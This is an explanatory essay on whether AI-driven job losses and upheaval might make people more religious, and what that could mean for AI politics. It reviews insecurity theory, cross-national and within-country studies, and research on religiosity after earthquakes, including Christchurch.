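# Would AI-driven social upheaval make people more religious, and what would that mean for AI politics?

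## The argument that AI upheaval would make people more religious

Social scientists have long disagreed about why some societies are more religious than others. In one well-known account, the political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argue that people are more religious where life is less safe, so rising safety brings secularization, a lasting fall in religious belief, practice or authority. Since the late 2010s, a few essayists, clergy and columnists have made the related argument that if many people lose their work, status or sense of safety because of artificial intelligence (AI), some of them will turn to religion. Here, "AI upheaval" means large, fast disruption of that kind, which could happen even in a country whose average income rises.

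Forecasts of how voters will treat AI in ten years will probably start from what voters think now. But current polls are a poor guide if AI changes how religious voters are and if religious people want different things from AI policy. Higgins (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *AI Has a God Problem*, describes churches as a new political risk for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. One pastor in the article, Joseph Hutchinson of Orangeburg, South Carolina, has preached for about 50 years and says his congregation's anxiety about AI exceeds any other he has heard, including anxiety about wars and the economy. He adds that predictions of doom lead people to conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. This is one pastor's account of a church of about 150 people, but fear of AI, religious belief and politics are already connected there.

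Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. AI will make many people insecure for a long time.
2. Insecurity raises religiosity, which is how religious a person or a population is.
3. Nothing else about AI cancels the rise.
4. More religious publics hold different views of AI.
5. Those views reach policy.

If each premise has a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the whole chain has about a 17% chance. The 70% is made up, and the calculation is a little too harsh because most of the premises can be partly true. For example, if AI cancelled half of a rise in religiosity, there would still be a rise. But the calculation does show how much must be true for the argument to hold. Premises 4 and 5 can hold without the first three. Hutchinson's congregation already exists and its members already vote, so churches could shape AI policy even if nobody became more devout. Evidence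 that churches have influence therefore doesn't show that a revival is happening.

### Who expects a revival, and who expects the opposite

The most explicit version came from a student, Reuben Siegman, in WUPR's *Religious Revival in an Automated Future* (2018). Siegman started from a survey in which the average AI expert expected machines to be able to take over almost all human tasks within 45 years. Earlier automation had moved American workers from farms and factories into services, but he reported economists' fears that no new sector would take them in this time. A universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every citizen, could replace the lost wages but not the dignity, company and daily structure that people get from a job. Siegman pointed to industrial towns where, according to the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, lost jobs had led to more deaths from suicide, drugs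 and alcohol. He argued that organized religion would grow because it offers what those towns lost. He also thought it could attract the many Americans who belong to no religion but call themselves spiritual.

His own example counts against the simplest reading of his argument, which is that job losses fill churches. The industrial towns have already lost jobs, yet Mahlobo and Kotkin (2026), in *Is There a New Religious Revival?*, describe a collapse in churchgoing among the American working class, even though they are sympathetic to the idea of a revival. They report that Case and Deaton link this collapse to those same deaths. Attendance might have fallen further without the layoffs, and AI could affect far more people than factory closures did, but joblessness plainly does not fill churches by itself.

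People who lose their work might also look for meaning outside religion. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, describes a common reply to worries about lost meaning, that people can find the goods of work in other activities, often better ones. Even First Things' *The Spiritual Windfall of AI*, which is hopeful about AI's spiritual effects, concedes that people without work may think about meaning or may escape into hedonism.

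Other writers expect a revival for reasons that have little to do with hardship. Colby's *Will AI Save Religion?* argues from comparative advantage, the idea that people put their effort where they do relatively best. Elites owe much of their standing to intellect, so Colby thinks that once machines reason better than they do, they will seek distinction in things machines cannot do, including spiritual experience, because it involves the body. Religion Watch's *AI as a dehumanizing or desecularizing force?* (2023) summarizes a similar argument the writer Liel Leibovitz made that year, that if software outperforms lawyers and doctors, people will have to learn to be soulful as well as clever. Ryan Panzer, a Lutheran writer who works in technology, suggests in Church Anew's *The Great Aw(AI)kening* that working faster with a chatbot feels hollow and may send people back to church. In February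 2023, Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher wrote in The Wall Street Journal's *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* that an apparently omniscient machine "may trigger a resurgence in mystic religiosity". They thought awe could cause this, and they worried about mass obedience to an authority whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

A person with a safe job and a good pension could feel any of this. So these writers could be right even if premise 2 is false, and studies of how people react to danger or poverty provide little evidence for or against their forecasts. Colby also claims that societies in upheaval tend to look for stability in tradition, which belongs with premise 2, but he gives no examples.

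Many people expect the opposite. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Religion Watch contrasts with Leibovitz, thinks AI will displace traditional religions and produce new ones. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told a reporter that "religion will be in trouble if we create other beings", in a story carried by the National Catholic Reporter. The main research on this side is *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), in which the psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues argue that automation itself weakens religion. If they are right, that counts against premise 3. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Is AI Making People Less Religious?*, though, Jackson thinks the process may polarize societies between the religious and the rest instead of causing uniform decline.

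Two forecasts fit neither camp. In 2026, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat described three possible futures. In one, AI persuades people that minds are only computers. In another, consciousness comes to seem more mysterious and religion gains. In the third, which lies between them, many people are unsettled and neither atheist nor devout. He said Silicon Valley often feels like this to him already. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a talk excerpted in *Tyler Cowen on AI* (2025), expects people to become part Christian, part Buddhist and part something else, with AIs as "oracles of a sort".

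Johnson (2026), in *Data Centers, Demons, and the De-Churching of America*, reverses the causal claim. After watching protests against data centers in Kentucky and elsewhere, he thinks that panic over AI spreads because people have lost their confidence in God's providence. He describes the crowds as mostly unchurched. His evidence is impressionistic, but the possibility is real, so a survey that found a positive or negative correlation between fear of AI and religiosity would not show which came first.

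### What counts as becoming more religious

Researchers measure religiosity by asking people what they believe, how important religion is to them, how often they pray, how often they attend services and whether they belong to a religion. These measures can give very different results. Panzer cites a 2023–2024 survey in which 63% of American adults call themselves Christian, while 33% of Americans say they go to church at least once a month. More importantly here, the measures can also change separately. Psychologists call personal belief and private prayer intrinsic religiosity, and someone can be high in it without entering a church, mosque or temple.

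In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, the largest employer, an insurance office, replaces most of its staff with AI. A pollster visits before the layoffs and again a year later.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who belong to a religion | 600 | 600 |
| People who attend services weekly | 200 | 200 |
| People who pray every day | 300 | 420 |
| Average importance of religion (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 5.6 |

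Here 120 people who already belonged to a religion have started to pray daily. The 600 members now rate the importance of religion at 8 on average, up from 7, and the other 400 still rate it at 2. A newspaper that looked at affiliation or attendance would report no change, but one that looked at prayer would report a jump from 30% to 42% and might well call it a revival.

The town's believers became more devout, which is deepening. Conversion is when non-believers become believers. If 50 of the 400 outsiders had come to believe and joined a church, affiliation would have risen to 650. If 50 members had also lost their faith and left that year, affiliation would have stayed at 600 even though 100 people had changed their beliefs. Siegman's forecast of growth in organized religion requires conversion, or at least the return of people who had drifted away. Deepening alone would mean more prayer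 but no more members. The two may also differ politically, because deepening adds nobody to the audience for a sermon about AI, though it may make the existing audience more willing to act on one.

San Francisco is a real case in which measures of religion diverge, though there attendance is the one that changed. Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* (2026) relays a San Francisco Standard report on technology workers who are turning to Christianity, some of them out of anxiety about the systems they build. The pastor of one church, Epic, says attendance is more than 30% above its pre-pandemic level, yet the city's Christian population is about the size it was a decade ago. Epic may have drawn people from other churches, brought lapsed Christians back, or gained newcomers to the city while other believers moved away. A single congregation's attendance count cannot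 show which of these happened.

The change Cowen forecasts would be even harder to detect, because a nominal Christian who takes advice on Buddhist practice from a chatbot would still tell a pollster they were Christian.

### What kind of insecurity AI would bring

"Insecurity" can mean economic insecurity, the risk of losing work or income, or existential insecurity, the risk of death, illness or bereavement. Some scholars include the first in the second. Inglehart, in *Cultural Evolution*, attributes growing support for xenophobic parties to declining existential security, and counts falling real incomes and falling job security as part of that decline. By his definition, a wave of AI layoffs would itself reduce existential security. By the narrower definition, whether it did would depend on the country. If a translator loses her job to software in a country where the state pays for her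 health care and most of her rent, she has an economic problem, but her chance of dying next year has hardly changed. If religiosity responds mainly to mortal danger, job losses from AI will raise it less in such countries than in those with weaker state support.

A risk can also be personal, affecting one's own life, or societal, threatening the whole community, including people it has not yet harmed. The translator's dismissal is personal, but the threat that AI will put her whole profession out of work is societal, and colleagues who still have jobs can fear it too. Hutchinson's parishioners, who ask about AI and the end times, seem worried about a danger that is both societal and existential, and they could worry about it without having lost any work. A societal threat could therefore spread a rise in religiosity further than unemployment would, because it reaches anyone who hears about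 it, while unemployment directly affects workers who lose their jobs, and their families.

Loss of status or purpose fits none of these categories well, and Siegman disagrees with insecurity theory about its effects. Suppose AI makes a country rich, and its government gives everyone a comfortable income and good medical care, but few people have jobs. Norris and Inglehart's reasoning implies that secularization would continue, because nearly everyone is safe, while Siegman would expect a revival, because nearly everyone has lost the structure that work gave them. The two accounts agree only about countries where AI takes people's jobs and nobody replaces the lost income.

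### Two routes from hardship to religion

One proposed way that insecurity could make people more religious is religious coping, in which people use belief or prayer to bear or make sense of events they cannot control. The Society Pages (2024), a sociology site, lists losing a job among the hardships people handle this way. Fenton and Shannahan (2025), in *Critical Review of Literature Report*, write that religious narratives are key for many people in Britain who lose a job or a loved one, and ask what pastoral work will fall to religious organizations if AI displaces millions of workers. These are general observations that neither source tests against what people did before and after a loss.

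If coping drives the effect, private prayer should rise after unpredictable events, but attendance need not change. State benefits should make only a modest difference, because a monthly payment does not help people understand why they were affected. Most of the change would probably come from religious people becoming more religious, since they already have a habit of prayer to fall back on. AI upheaval would fit this mechanism better if it came as dismissals without warning than as ten years of reduced hiring that everyone could see coming.

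The other mechanism is religious insurance, in which people join or stay in a congregation because its members help one another in hardship. Mahlobo and Kotkin cite a study of the twentieth-century American South that found markedly higher church membership in counties more exposed to oil price swings. Banks and public safety nets there were weak, and churches provided emergency cash, food and job referrals. Mahlobo and Kotkin also credit the Muslim Brotherhood's mass following in the Middle East partly to its network of hospitals, schools and emergency aid.

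If religion works as insurance, attendance should rise after income loss where the state gives little help, and hardly move where unemployment pay is generous. Belief need not change, since people may attend because other members know who is hiring. Some people should also join before they lose any income, because a family that joins only after a layoff has a weaker claim on its neighbors. This fits the pattern in the oil counties, where membership was higher where people were more exposed to risk.

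This mechanism may work less well when AI causes the job losses. A congregation can support a few unemployed members from the wages of the others, but if AI eliminates half the members' jobs in one year, too few wages remain. The oil counties presumably had the same problem whenever oil prices fell, and people there joined churches anyway, so the mechanism could still work. But the problem suggests that a congregation with mixed occupations or a wealthy national body behind it would hold up better than one whose members mostly do the same kind of work, such as accounting.

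The two mechanisms could in principle be distinguished by comparing two countries with similar AI layoffs, one with generous benefits and one with almost none. If people turn to religion to cope, more of them would pray in both countries, but if they turn to it for insurance, attendance at services would rise only in the country with almost no benefits.

The coping and insurance arguments explain religious participation by people's needs. Sociologists and economists who favor the religious-economy view, including Rodney Stark and Laurence Iannaccone, explain it by the supply of religious organizations. They treat these organizations as competitors in a market, and argue that participation is high where many groups compete for members and low where a state church has a monopoly or the government suppresses religion. Colby uses this view to explain why the United States stayed more religious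 than Europe, and expects the gap to persist in an AI future. Critics of this view answer that when many faiths compete, people share fewer beliefs, and shared belief helps keep a religious community together. If the supply view is right, the same wave of layoffs could fill churches in a country with energetic, competing congregations and barely raise attendance in one without them. AI might also alter the supply directly. Epic's pastor says that most of his new congregants found the church through ChatGPT, and a chatbot that makes a church easier to find can raise its attendance even if no one's need for religion has grown.

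## Insecurity and religion across countries

The best-known evidence for premise 2, that insecurity raises religiosity, comes from comparing countries. People in Nigeria, Bangladesh and El Salvador attend services and pray far more often than people in Denmark or Japan, and their lives are much less safe. Norris and Inglehart built insecurity theory on this pattern in *Sacred and Secular* (2004).

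Their theory starts with the hunger, disease, disasters and violence that kill many people early in poor countries. Economic growth, clinics, schools and welfare payments reduce those dangers. Growth that enriches only an elite reduces them much less, so the theory treats equality as part of security. People who grow up taking survival for granted feel less need to believe that a higher power will make things turn out well. They also have less need for the fixed rules that reassure people with little margin for error. Religion becomes less important to them, so they pray less and attend fewer services.

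Two details matter for AI. Norris and Inglehart expect security to affect people's religiosity most during their formative years, and they suspect that danger to a whole society affects it more than danger to one person. They point out that a wealthy family in a gated community in Lagos still lives with crime and political instability, while an unemployed refugee in Stockholm can see a doctor and send her children to school.

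This theory is about change over time, but most of the evidence for it compares different countries at one time. In *Rising Security and Religious Decline*, Molteni (2024) sorts the research by whether the insecurity affects a society or an individual, and by whether researchers compared different countries or people, or followed the same ones over time. He finds very different answers to the four resulting questions.

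| | Comparing different countries or people | Following the same country or person |
|---|---|---|
| **Insecurity of the society** | Are safer countries less religious? Yes, clearly. | Does a country become less religious as it becomes safer? Results conflict. |
| **Insecurity of the individual** | Are people with insecure lives more religious? Slightly, and bereavement matters most. | Do people become more religious when their lives get worse? Hardly, except after a partner's death. |

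The AI argument is about what happens when security changes, so it depends on the right-hand column, but nearly all the strong evidence is in the top left cell. The exception for a partner's death comes from *In Need of Religion, Insecurity and Religiosity in Contemporary Europe* (Molteni, 2017), a doctoral thesis that used surveys following people in Germany and Britain over time.

### Differences between countries

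Norris and Inglehart used the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which asked people in almost 80 societies about religion between 1981 and 2001. They then correlated each country's average attendance and prayer with measures of how safe life was there. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Each of these covers between 59 and 73 countries:

| Indicator | Attendance | Prayer |
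|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index (income, education and life expectancy) | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| Income inequality | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Infant mortality | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Doctors per 100,000 people | −0.58 | −0.71 |
| School enrollment | −0.49 | −0.44 |

Human development and inequality together accounted for 46% of the variation in religious attendance across 56 societies, a large share for two measures unrelated to doctrine or clergy. Adding how important people said religion was raised the figure to about two-thirds, and development and inequality no longer had a statistically significant effect. The study interprets this as confirmation that security reduces attendance by making religion matter less to people. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because importance and attendance are both measures of religiosity, and one would predict the other whatever had caused them.

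Later researchers using other surveys have mostly found the same pattern. Molteni lists low life expectancy, high unemployment, war and low welfare spending as correlates of high religiosity. Inglehart's later chapter *What's Causing Secularization?* adds that countries that were once especially vulnerable to disease remain more religious today.

A person's country matters much more for religious attendance than their own situation. The sociologists Stijn Ruiter and Frank van Tubergen, whose work Molteni reviews, attributed almost 40% of the variation in attendance to the country people live in. The death of a partner has the most consistent effect of any personal misfortune, but it is associated with an increase of only about four percentage points in the chance of attending services monthly. This suggests that AI layoffs would affect religiosity mostly through their effects on society as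 a whole. If a tenth of workers lost their jobs but hospitals, schools and police kept working, the country would still be safe by most of these indicators.

The link is also strongest between countries at very different levels of development. In Norris and Inglehart's data, 49% of people in agrarian societies attended services weekly, against 25% in industrial and 22% in postindustrial ones, so nearly all of the difference is between agrarian societies and the rest. When Molteni compared countries within single continents in an earlier study, the association was no longer significant. That may be partly because each continent has fewer countries, but other researchers have also found little association among European countries.

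### Inequality and the United States

The United States was long the standard counterexample to theories of secularization, since it was both rich and religious. Human development cannot explain why it is more religious than other rich countries, because they all score high on it. Norris and Inglehart (2006), in *Sellers or Buyers in Religious Markets?*, point to inequality instead. Across 18 rich countries, inequality correlated with attendance at 0.50 and with prayer at 0.61, and the United States was near the top on both inequality and religiosity. Even middle-class Americans, they argue, worry more than Europeans about losing medical cover or being fired arbitrarily. In a 2009 item on The Society Pages, Ruiter similarly says that Americans can climb the social ladder quickly but also fall off it very hard.

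If they are right, AI could make a rich country more religious without making it poorer, as long as it made incomes much less equal or jobs much easier to lose.

Within rich countries, differences between income groups fit this account only for some measures of religiosity. In the United States, 66% of people in the lowest income group prayed daily, compared with 47% in the highest. But across the postindustrial societies in *Sacred and Secular*, 22% of both the poorest and the richest income groups attended services weekly. Religious coping would produce more prayer without more attendance, whereas religious insurance would not. However, poor people in rich countries are more likely to be old, and older people are more religious for other reasons.

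Norris and Inglehart also tested the religious-economy view, in which competition between religious groups raises attendance. Religious diversity had almost no correlation with attendance across rich countries (0.02), but they measured diversity among the major faiths of a whole country, which misses competition between neighboring congregations. Their measure of how little the state regulates religion correlated with attendance at 0.43. They set this aside as not statistically significant, while accepting the 0.50 correlation for inequality. Both figures come from 18 countries, too few for the difference between them to show which theory is better.

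### Changes within countries

A strong correlation between countries can exist even if security has no effect inside any of them. Take three imaginary countries, with security scored from 0 to 100:

| Country | Security, 1980 | Weekly attendance, 1980 | Security, 2010 | Weekly attendance, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 70% | 40 | 70% |
| B | 50 | 45% | 60 | 45% |
| C | 70 | 20% | 80 | 20% |

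Security and attendance have a perfect negative correlation (−1) across the countries in both 1980 and 2010. Yet between those years security rose by 10 points in every country and attendance did not change. A researcher who had only the 2010 figures would not see this, and might predict that if AI cut country C's security from 80 to 60, attendance there would rise from 20% to 45%, the level in country B. Something else must have caused the differences between the countries before 1980. Perhaps C's government took over schools and hospitals from the church in the nineteenth century, which made people safer and also reduced their contact with the clergy.

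Following each country over time avoids this mistake, because a country's fixed features, such as its early history, cannot by themselves explain a change in its church attendance. Te Grotenhuis and colleagues (2015) make this argument in *The between and within Effects of Social Security on Church Attendance*, using European data from 1980 to 1998 to show that comparisons between countries can mislead.

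Researchers who have followed countries over time disagree about whether falling church attendance is linked to rising incomes or to welfare spending. Van Ingen and Moor, in *Explanations of changes in church attendance between 1970 and 2009*, studied 51 countries and found that attendance fell as incomes and life expectancy rose. Changes in inequality and welfare spending made no clear difference. Te Grotenhuis and colleagues also found that attendance fell as incomes rose in affluent European countries. Higher social security spending went with higher attendance in some of those countries and lower attendance in others, and the average effect was zero. By contrast, the sociologist Ingrid Storm studied a small group of European countries and found that attendance fell where welfare spending rose, while economic growth had no significant effect once she allowed for the passage of time.

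Controlling for time matters because European incomes rose in most years of this period while attendance drifted down. Two such trends will be correlated even if neither affects the other, so the effect of growth that the other teams found may be partly spurious.

Jochen Hirschle's results from 13 European countries pose a different problem for insecurity theory. Economic growth was associated with less religious practice, but religious values did not change. Under insecurity theory, the values should change first. His finding fits a simpler explanation, that people with more money have more things to do on Sundays besides attending services. If so, people who lost their income to AI might return to services without believing any more than before.

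Molteni attributes some of the disagreement to the teams having studied different countries. Whatever the reason, this research gives no reliable estimate of how much religiosity would rise if a country's security fell by a given amount.

Studies disagree about whether welfare spending makes people less religious, so it is uncertain whether generous benefits for workers displaced by AI would keep them from turning to churches. Van Tubergen thinks Dutch churches emptied because the welfare state gave people security outside them, as the insurance mechanism would predict. Comparisons between countries support this explanation, but among studies that track change over time, only Storm's does.

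### The fall in religion after 2007

Inglehart's later *Giving Up on God* (2021) tries to explain a much faster decline in religion. He writes that between 1981 and 2007, people became more religious in 33 of 49 countries, including most former communist and most developing countries. From about 2007 to 2019, people became less religious in 43 of the same 49. The measure he stresses is how important people say God is in their lives, according to a book note from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. The United States, the old counterexample, became less religious faster than most.

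In *Why is religion suddenly declining?* (Oxford University Press, 2020), he still attributes the decline to security, but with a long delay. When many children died young, women had to bear five to eight children each to keep the population stable. Religions encouraged this by teaching absolute rules against divorce, abortion, contraception and homosexuality. Better health removed the need for large families, but people held on to the norms they had learned as children. Support for individual choice became dominant in rich countries only after whole generations had grown up in safety.

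Inglehart's chapter *Secularization Accelerates in High-Income Countries* adds a tipping point to the theory. People's wish for approval holds change back while the old norms dominate and speeds it up once the new norms do. This would let religiosity fall faster than generations replace one another. The theory depends on this, because only about a fifth of adults are replaced in 13 years. Inglehart also attributes part of the American decline to the Republican Party's adoption of conservative Christian positions, which he argues drove young liberals away from religion.

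The delay makes the theory harder to test, since a delay of unknown length can fit almost any date. The timing also fits the theory poorly, because the fall in religiosity began at about the time a global financial crisis made jobs and savings less secure. American religiosity dropped although American income inequality did not, which should not have happened if inequality had been keeping Americans religious.

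Inglehart wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic that if it lasted for decades, or led to an enduring Great Depression, his theory implied that recent cultural changes would reverse. Five bad years for office workers would not meet that standard. He thought a long reversal unlikely because technological innovation keeps raising prosperity and life expectancy. But the argument that AI would make people more religious depends on an innovation making many people less secure.

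### Other explanations for the pattern

Security, schooling and city life have spread together, so it is hard to tell which of them reduced religiosity. The Human Development Index includes education, so part of the 46% in *Sacred and Secular* may be due to schooling. Norris and Inglehart admit that separating these causes is difficult, "if not impossible". They argue that if a scientific outlook had caused the decline, societies with more faith in science should be less religious, but in their data such societies are often more religious.

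That answers only one version of the objection, because schools and universities could weaken religion in other ways, such as by taking young people away from their home congregations. Van Ingen and Moor found that the expansion of higher education predicted changes in attendance better than anything else they measured. But Martin Lang and Radim Chvaja tested insecurity directly against rationalization in 2024, using a method they had registered before gathering data, and PCI RR, the body that reviewed their plan, describes a slight effect of insecurity. If education is the main cause, AI layoffs would do little to reverse secularization, because people keep their schooling when they lose their jobs.

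Causation could also run from religion to insecurity. Max Weber argued that Protestant values helped capitalism develop, and later scholars have argued that religiosity shapes economic growth and welfare states. Norris and Inglehart reply that no generally accepted theory holds that all forms of religion slow development, and that such a theory would not easily explain why religiosity is also associated with low immunization and high child mortality. Their reply is more persuasive for child mortality than for welfare spending. Where churches already run hospitals and poor relief, voters may see less need for the state to provide them, in which case religiosity would lead to low welfare spending.

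A further objection is that falling security has seldom reversed secularization for long. Molteni calls the theory's ability to explain revivals "only apparent", citing work by Steve Bruce and David Voas on British churches. The rises in religiosity that researchers have found after earthquakes and epidemics were mostly modest and short. Defenders of the theory can answer that few secular countries have been insecure for long enough to test it. Norris and Inglehart's example of collapsing security is Argentina in 2001, where teachers, office workers and civil servants who had lost their jobs and savings came to depend on soup kitchens. Many people fear something similar from AI, but the worst of Argentina's crisis lasted a few years, too short a time for a generation of children to grow up in it.

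The former communist countries don't clearly show whether insecurity makes people more religious. Life in many of them became less secure in the 1990s, and people in most of them became more religious. But governments there had also stopped repressing religion, which could have produced a revival even without hardship.

### Childhood and the speed of a revival

Most adults keep roughly the religion they grew up with. Secularization therefore happens mainly as old believers die and less religious young people replace them. In the rich countries that Norris and Inglehart studied, people born after the Second World War attended services much less than people born between the wars. In agrarian societies, young and old attended about equally often. If people simply became more devout with age, the old would attend more in agrarian societies too.

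Molteni complains that researchers usually compare people's religiosity with conditions at the time of the interview, even though those people grew up decades earlier. *Sacred and Secular* emphasizes formative years but has the same problem, since it compares countries' development around 2000 with the religiosity of adults, some of whom were born before 1926. This does little harm when countries keep roughly the same rank in development for decades, but it is a poor way to detect the effect of a recent shock.

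Immerzeel and van Tubergen came closer to a proper test in a study of 26 European countries. They found that people who grew up with unemployed parents were more religious as adults. This is probably the best support here for expecting AI layoffs to have a lasting effect on religiosity, because it concerns lost jobs in Europe rather than famine or war. But the study compares different adults, and the parents who lost their jobs may have been more religious to begin with, or may have lived in poorer and more traditional regions.

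If insecurity makes people religious mainly by affecting them as children, a religious revival would be slow. Suppose AI upheaval makes everyone born after it begins 10 percentage points more likely to be religious as an adult, and a country's adults are spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 78. The religious share of adults does not change for the first 18 years. After 30 years, a fifth of adults were born after the upheaval began, so the share is up by 2 points. The full 10-point rise takes 78 years. The insecurity would have to last for most of that time, since children born after it ended would grow up safe.

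For insecurity to make people more religious, parents would also need a religion to pass on. In Molteni's account, religion helps people cope mainly if they learned it as children, and parents teach it when people around them usually cope that way. He argues that moving from Rwanda's level of security to Sweden's probably reduces religiosity, but that the difference between France's and Belgium's does not matter. Once a country has modernized enough, many parents stop raising their children religiously, and religiosity keeps falling with little further influence from security.

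If a country like Sweden went through a long depression caused by AI, Inglehart's theory implies that religion would eventually recover, while Molteni's implies that it mostly would not, because too few parents would have any religion to teach. No highly secular rich country has yet gone through decades of insecurity, so there is no clear historical test of these predictions.

Outside the rich world, AI might affect religion by delaying its decline. Molteni thinks that most African countries have not begun to secularize because life there is still too insecure. If AI held back their development, for instance by taking over service jobs that might have made them richer, religion could stay strong there for longer. This could affect how religious the world is overall even if nobody became more devout. Norris and Inglehart already expected the world as a whole to become more religious while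 rich countries secularized, because people in religious countries have more children.

Muslim-majority countries don't fit the theory well. Many have reached middling levels of development without younger generations becoming much less religious. Molteni thinks this is because Islam there is part of people's social and cultural identity and not just a way of coping with hardship. If so, whether AI makes people there more or less secure may have little effect on how religious they are.

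## Religion after earthquakes, terror attacks and epidemics

Dangerous countries differ from safe ones in schooling, history and much else, so comparing them cannot show that danger made anyone religious. Comparing individuals has a similar weakness. People who have gone through cancer, alcoholism or divorce are more religious than others on average, but the economist Jeanet Bentzen (2018), in *Why are some societies more religious than others?*, points out that the way people live partly determines whether they suffer such misfortunes and may also affect how religious they are. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning something unpleasant at random. In one experiment she describes, half of a group of 28 Michigan students answered questions such as what would happen to them when they died. Those students were then more likely to express belief in God, though such a small group is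 weak evidence about people in general.

A sudden disaster comes closer to a large-scale experiment. Nobody can predict an earthquake, and where it hits doesn't depend on how devout people there are. If researchers have surveys on religion from before and after the earthquake, they can compare the change in the places it hit with the change elsewhere. This comparison removes the effects of fixed differences between the places and of events that affected the whole country, such as recessions or elections.

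The method has a drawback for the AI argument because it measures how people react to a shock within weeks or years, while premise 2 is mostly about insecurity that lasts much longer.

### Districts before and after earthquakes

The broadest study of this kind is Bentzen's *Acts of God?* (2019). She combined the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which recorded the district (usually a state or province) of each interview, with US Geological Survey data on the date, place and strength of every sizable earthquake since 1973. She counted a district as hit if an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more struck within 100 km of its border between two waves of the survey. She then compared the change in the district's average religiosity between the waves, which were about five years apart, with the change in other districts of the same country over the same period. The surveys questioned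 different people each time, so she could follow districts but not individuals.

She dropped 38 cases in which the earthquake struck in the same year as the interviews, because she could not tell which came first. These included the districts with an earthquake inside their borders, so her results describe people who lived near a disaster, many of whom would have had friends or relatives in it, rather than people living where it struck.

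The table gives her estimates on a scale from 0 to 100, with a range of about two standard errors on either side.

| Measure | Change relative to districts without an earthquake | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | +7.6 | 3 to 12 |
| Share calling themselves religious | +5.3 | 1 to 9 |
| Attendance at services | +3.4 | −3 to 9 |

A rise of 7.6 points is large enough to move a district from the middle of the ranking of changes in religiosity to about the 80th percentile. Bentzen concludes that earthquakes increase personal belief and leave churchgoing unchanged, as religious coping would predict. Her figures don't establish that churchgoing is unchanged, because the range includes both zero and an effect as big as the one on belief.

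The raw averages differ by only 2 points: the importance of God rose by 1.8 points in the 39 cases where an earthquake had struck and fell by 0.2 points in the 327 where none had. Most of the gap between this difference and Bentzen's estimate of 7.6 points probably comes from comparing districts within the same country and period. If the importance of God fell by 6 points across a country but held steady in the one province near an earthquake, the raw average would show no rise there, while Bentzen's method would count a rise of 6 points. That is the right way to count, but some of the measured rise may be the absence of a decline seen elsewhere in the country. The estimate also depends on fewer than 39 cases, since a country where every district or no district was hit contributes nothing to it.

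Bentzen used a placebo test to check whether religiosity was already rising in those districts for some other reason. She tested whether an earthquake in the next period was associated with a change in religiosity in the current one. Because a future earthquake can't affect people now, an association would have pointed to an existing trend. For the importance of God, the estimate was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

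Earthquakes seem to have a larger effect where they are unexpected. An earthquake raised the importance people placed on God by an estimated 9 points or so where earthquakes are rare, compared with about 2 points in places that had seen seven or more since 1973. Only 13 districts were in the latter group, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

The effect on how important God was to people lasted up to 9 to 12 years, but the effect on whether they called themselves religious, which Bentzen treats as a sign of conversion, was gone after about three. She found no effect on attendance at any point, though she could not rule out one that lasted less than three years.

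### Storms, risk and the children of immigrants

Bentzen also compared places by their long-term risk of disaster. Within countries, people who lived 1,000 km closer to a high-risk earthquake zone scored about 6 points higher on a combined measure of religiosity. Tsunami risk had a similar association with religiosity, but tropical storm risk had none. She attributes the difference to storm forecasts, which give people time to board up their windows or leave, so they have less need of religion to cope.

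That would support the expectation that sudden AI layoffs would have more effect than ones people saw coming. But the storm comparison is weaker evidence than the earthquake study, because it compares different places at one time and only 129 of the districts were within 1,000 km of a storm zone. Volcanic risk, which she also classes as unpredictable, had no clear effect across all districts and only a small one among those nearest to volcanoes.

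Bentzen used European Social Survey data on 17,587 second-generation immigrants to test whether any effect of earthquakes on religiosity persists across generations. Among those living in the same country, people whose parents came from countries 1,000 km closer to a high-risk earthquake zone scored about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale of private prayer. Adjusting for education, geography and other characteristics reduced the difference to about 3 points. The results for attendance at religious services and for how religious people said they were were less robust.

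This is at least consistent with Norris and Inglehart's view that danger shapes religion mainly through upbringing. The effect of a single earthquake fades, but parents in a dangerous place may keep teaching their children to pray, and some of those children may emigrate and teach their own. Here, though, Bentzen again compares people whose families come from different countries, and those countries differ in ways other than earthquake risk.

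Two of Bentzen's side results bear directly on job losses. Belief was stronger in countries where earthquakes killed or affected more people, but not in countries where they did more economic damage. She warns against relying on this comparison, because a country's losses depend on how developed it is. If that result holds up, it suggests that people turn to God much more when they fear for lives than when they lose property. But the association between earthquake risk and religiosity was stronger among the unemployed, even after she controlled for income. She suggests that jobs give people social contacts who help them cope. Unemployment might then have little effect on religiosity by itself but make people more likely to turn to religion when something else frightens them.

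### Christchurch

On 22 February 2011, an earthquake killed 185 people in Christchurch, New Zealand, and ruined both of the city's cathedrals. A national survey had asked people in late 2009 whether they identified with a religion or spiritual group, and it asked them again in late 2011. In *Faith after an Earthquake*, Sibley and Bulbulia (2012) could therefore follow the same 3,745 people over time, which Bentzen could not do. These people included 501 who had been living in Canterbury, the region around the city.

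| | Canterbury | Rest of New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Religious in 2009 | 40.7% | 46.4% |
| Religious in 2011 | 44.1% | 44.8% |
| Non-religious people who took up a religion | 14% | 10% |
| Religious people who gave theirs up | 13% | 15% |

Religious affiliation rose by 3.4 percentage points in Canterbury. Elsewhere it fell by 1.6 points, in line with New Zealand's long decline. The difference came mostly from people joining, so this is evidence that people in a secular country converted after a disaster.

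This evidence is limited. Among the Canterbury respondents, 43 took up a religion and 26 gave one up, a net gain of 17. Only about one in six of the people first approached replied to the survey, and four in ten of those who replied had dropped out by 2011. Sibley and Bulbulia's test compares the whole mix of believers, converts, leavers and non-believers in the two areas, so its result partly reflects that Canterbury was less religious to begin with. However, they found a similar pattern when they grouped people by whether they said the earthquakes had personally affected them, regardless of where they lived.

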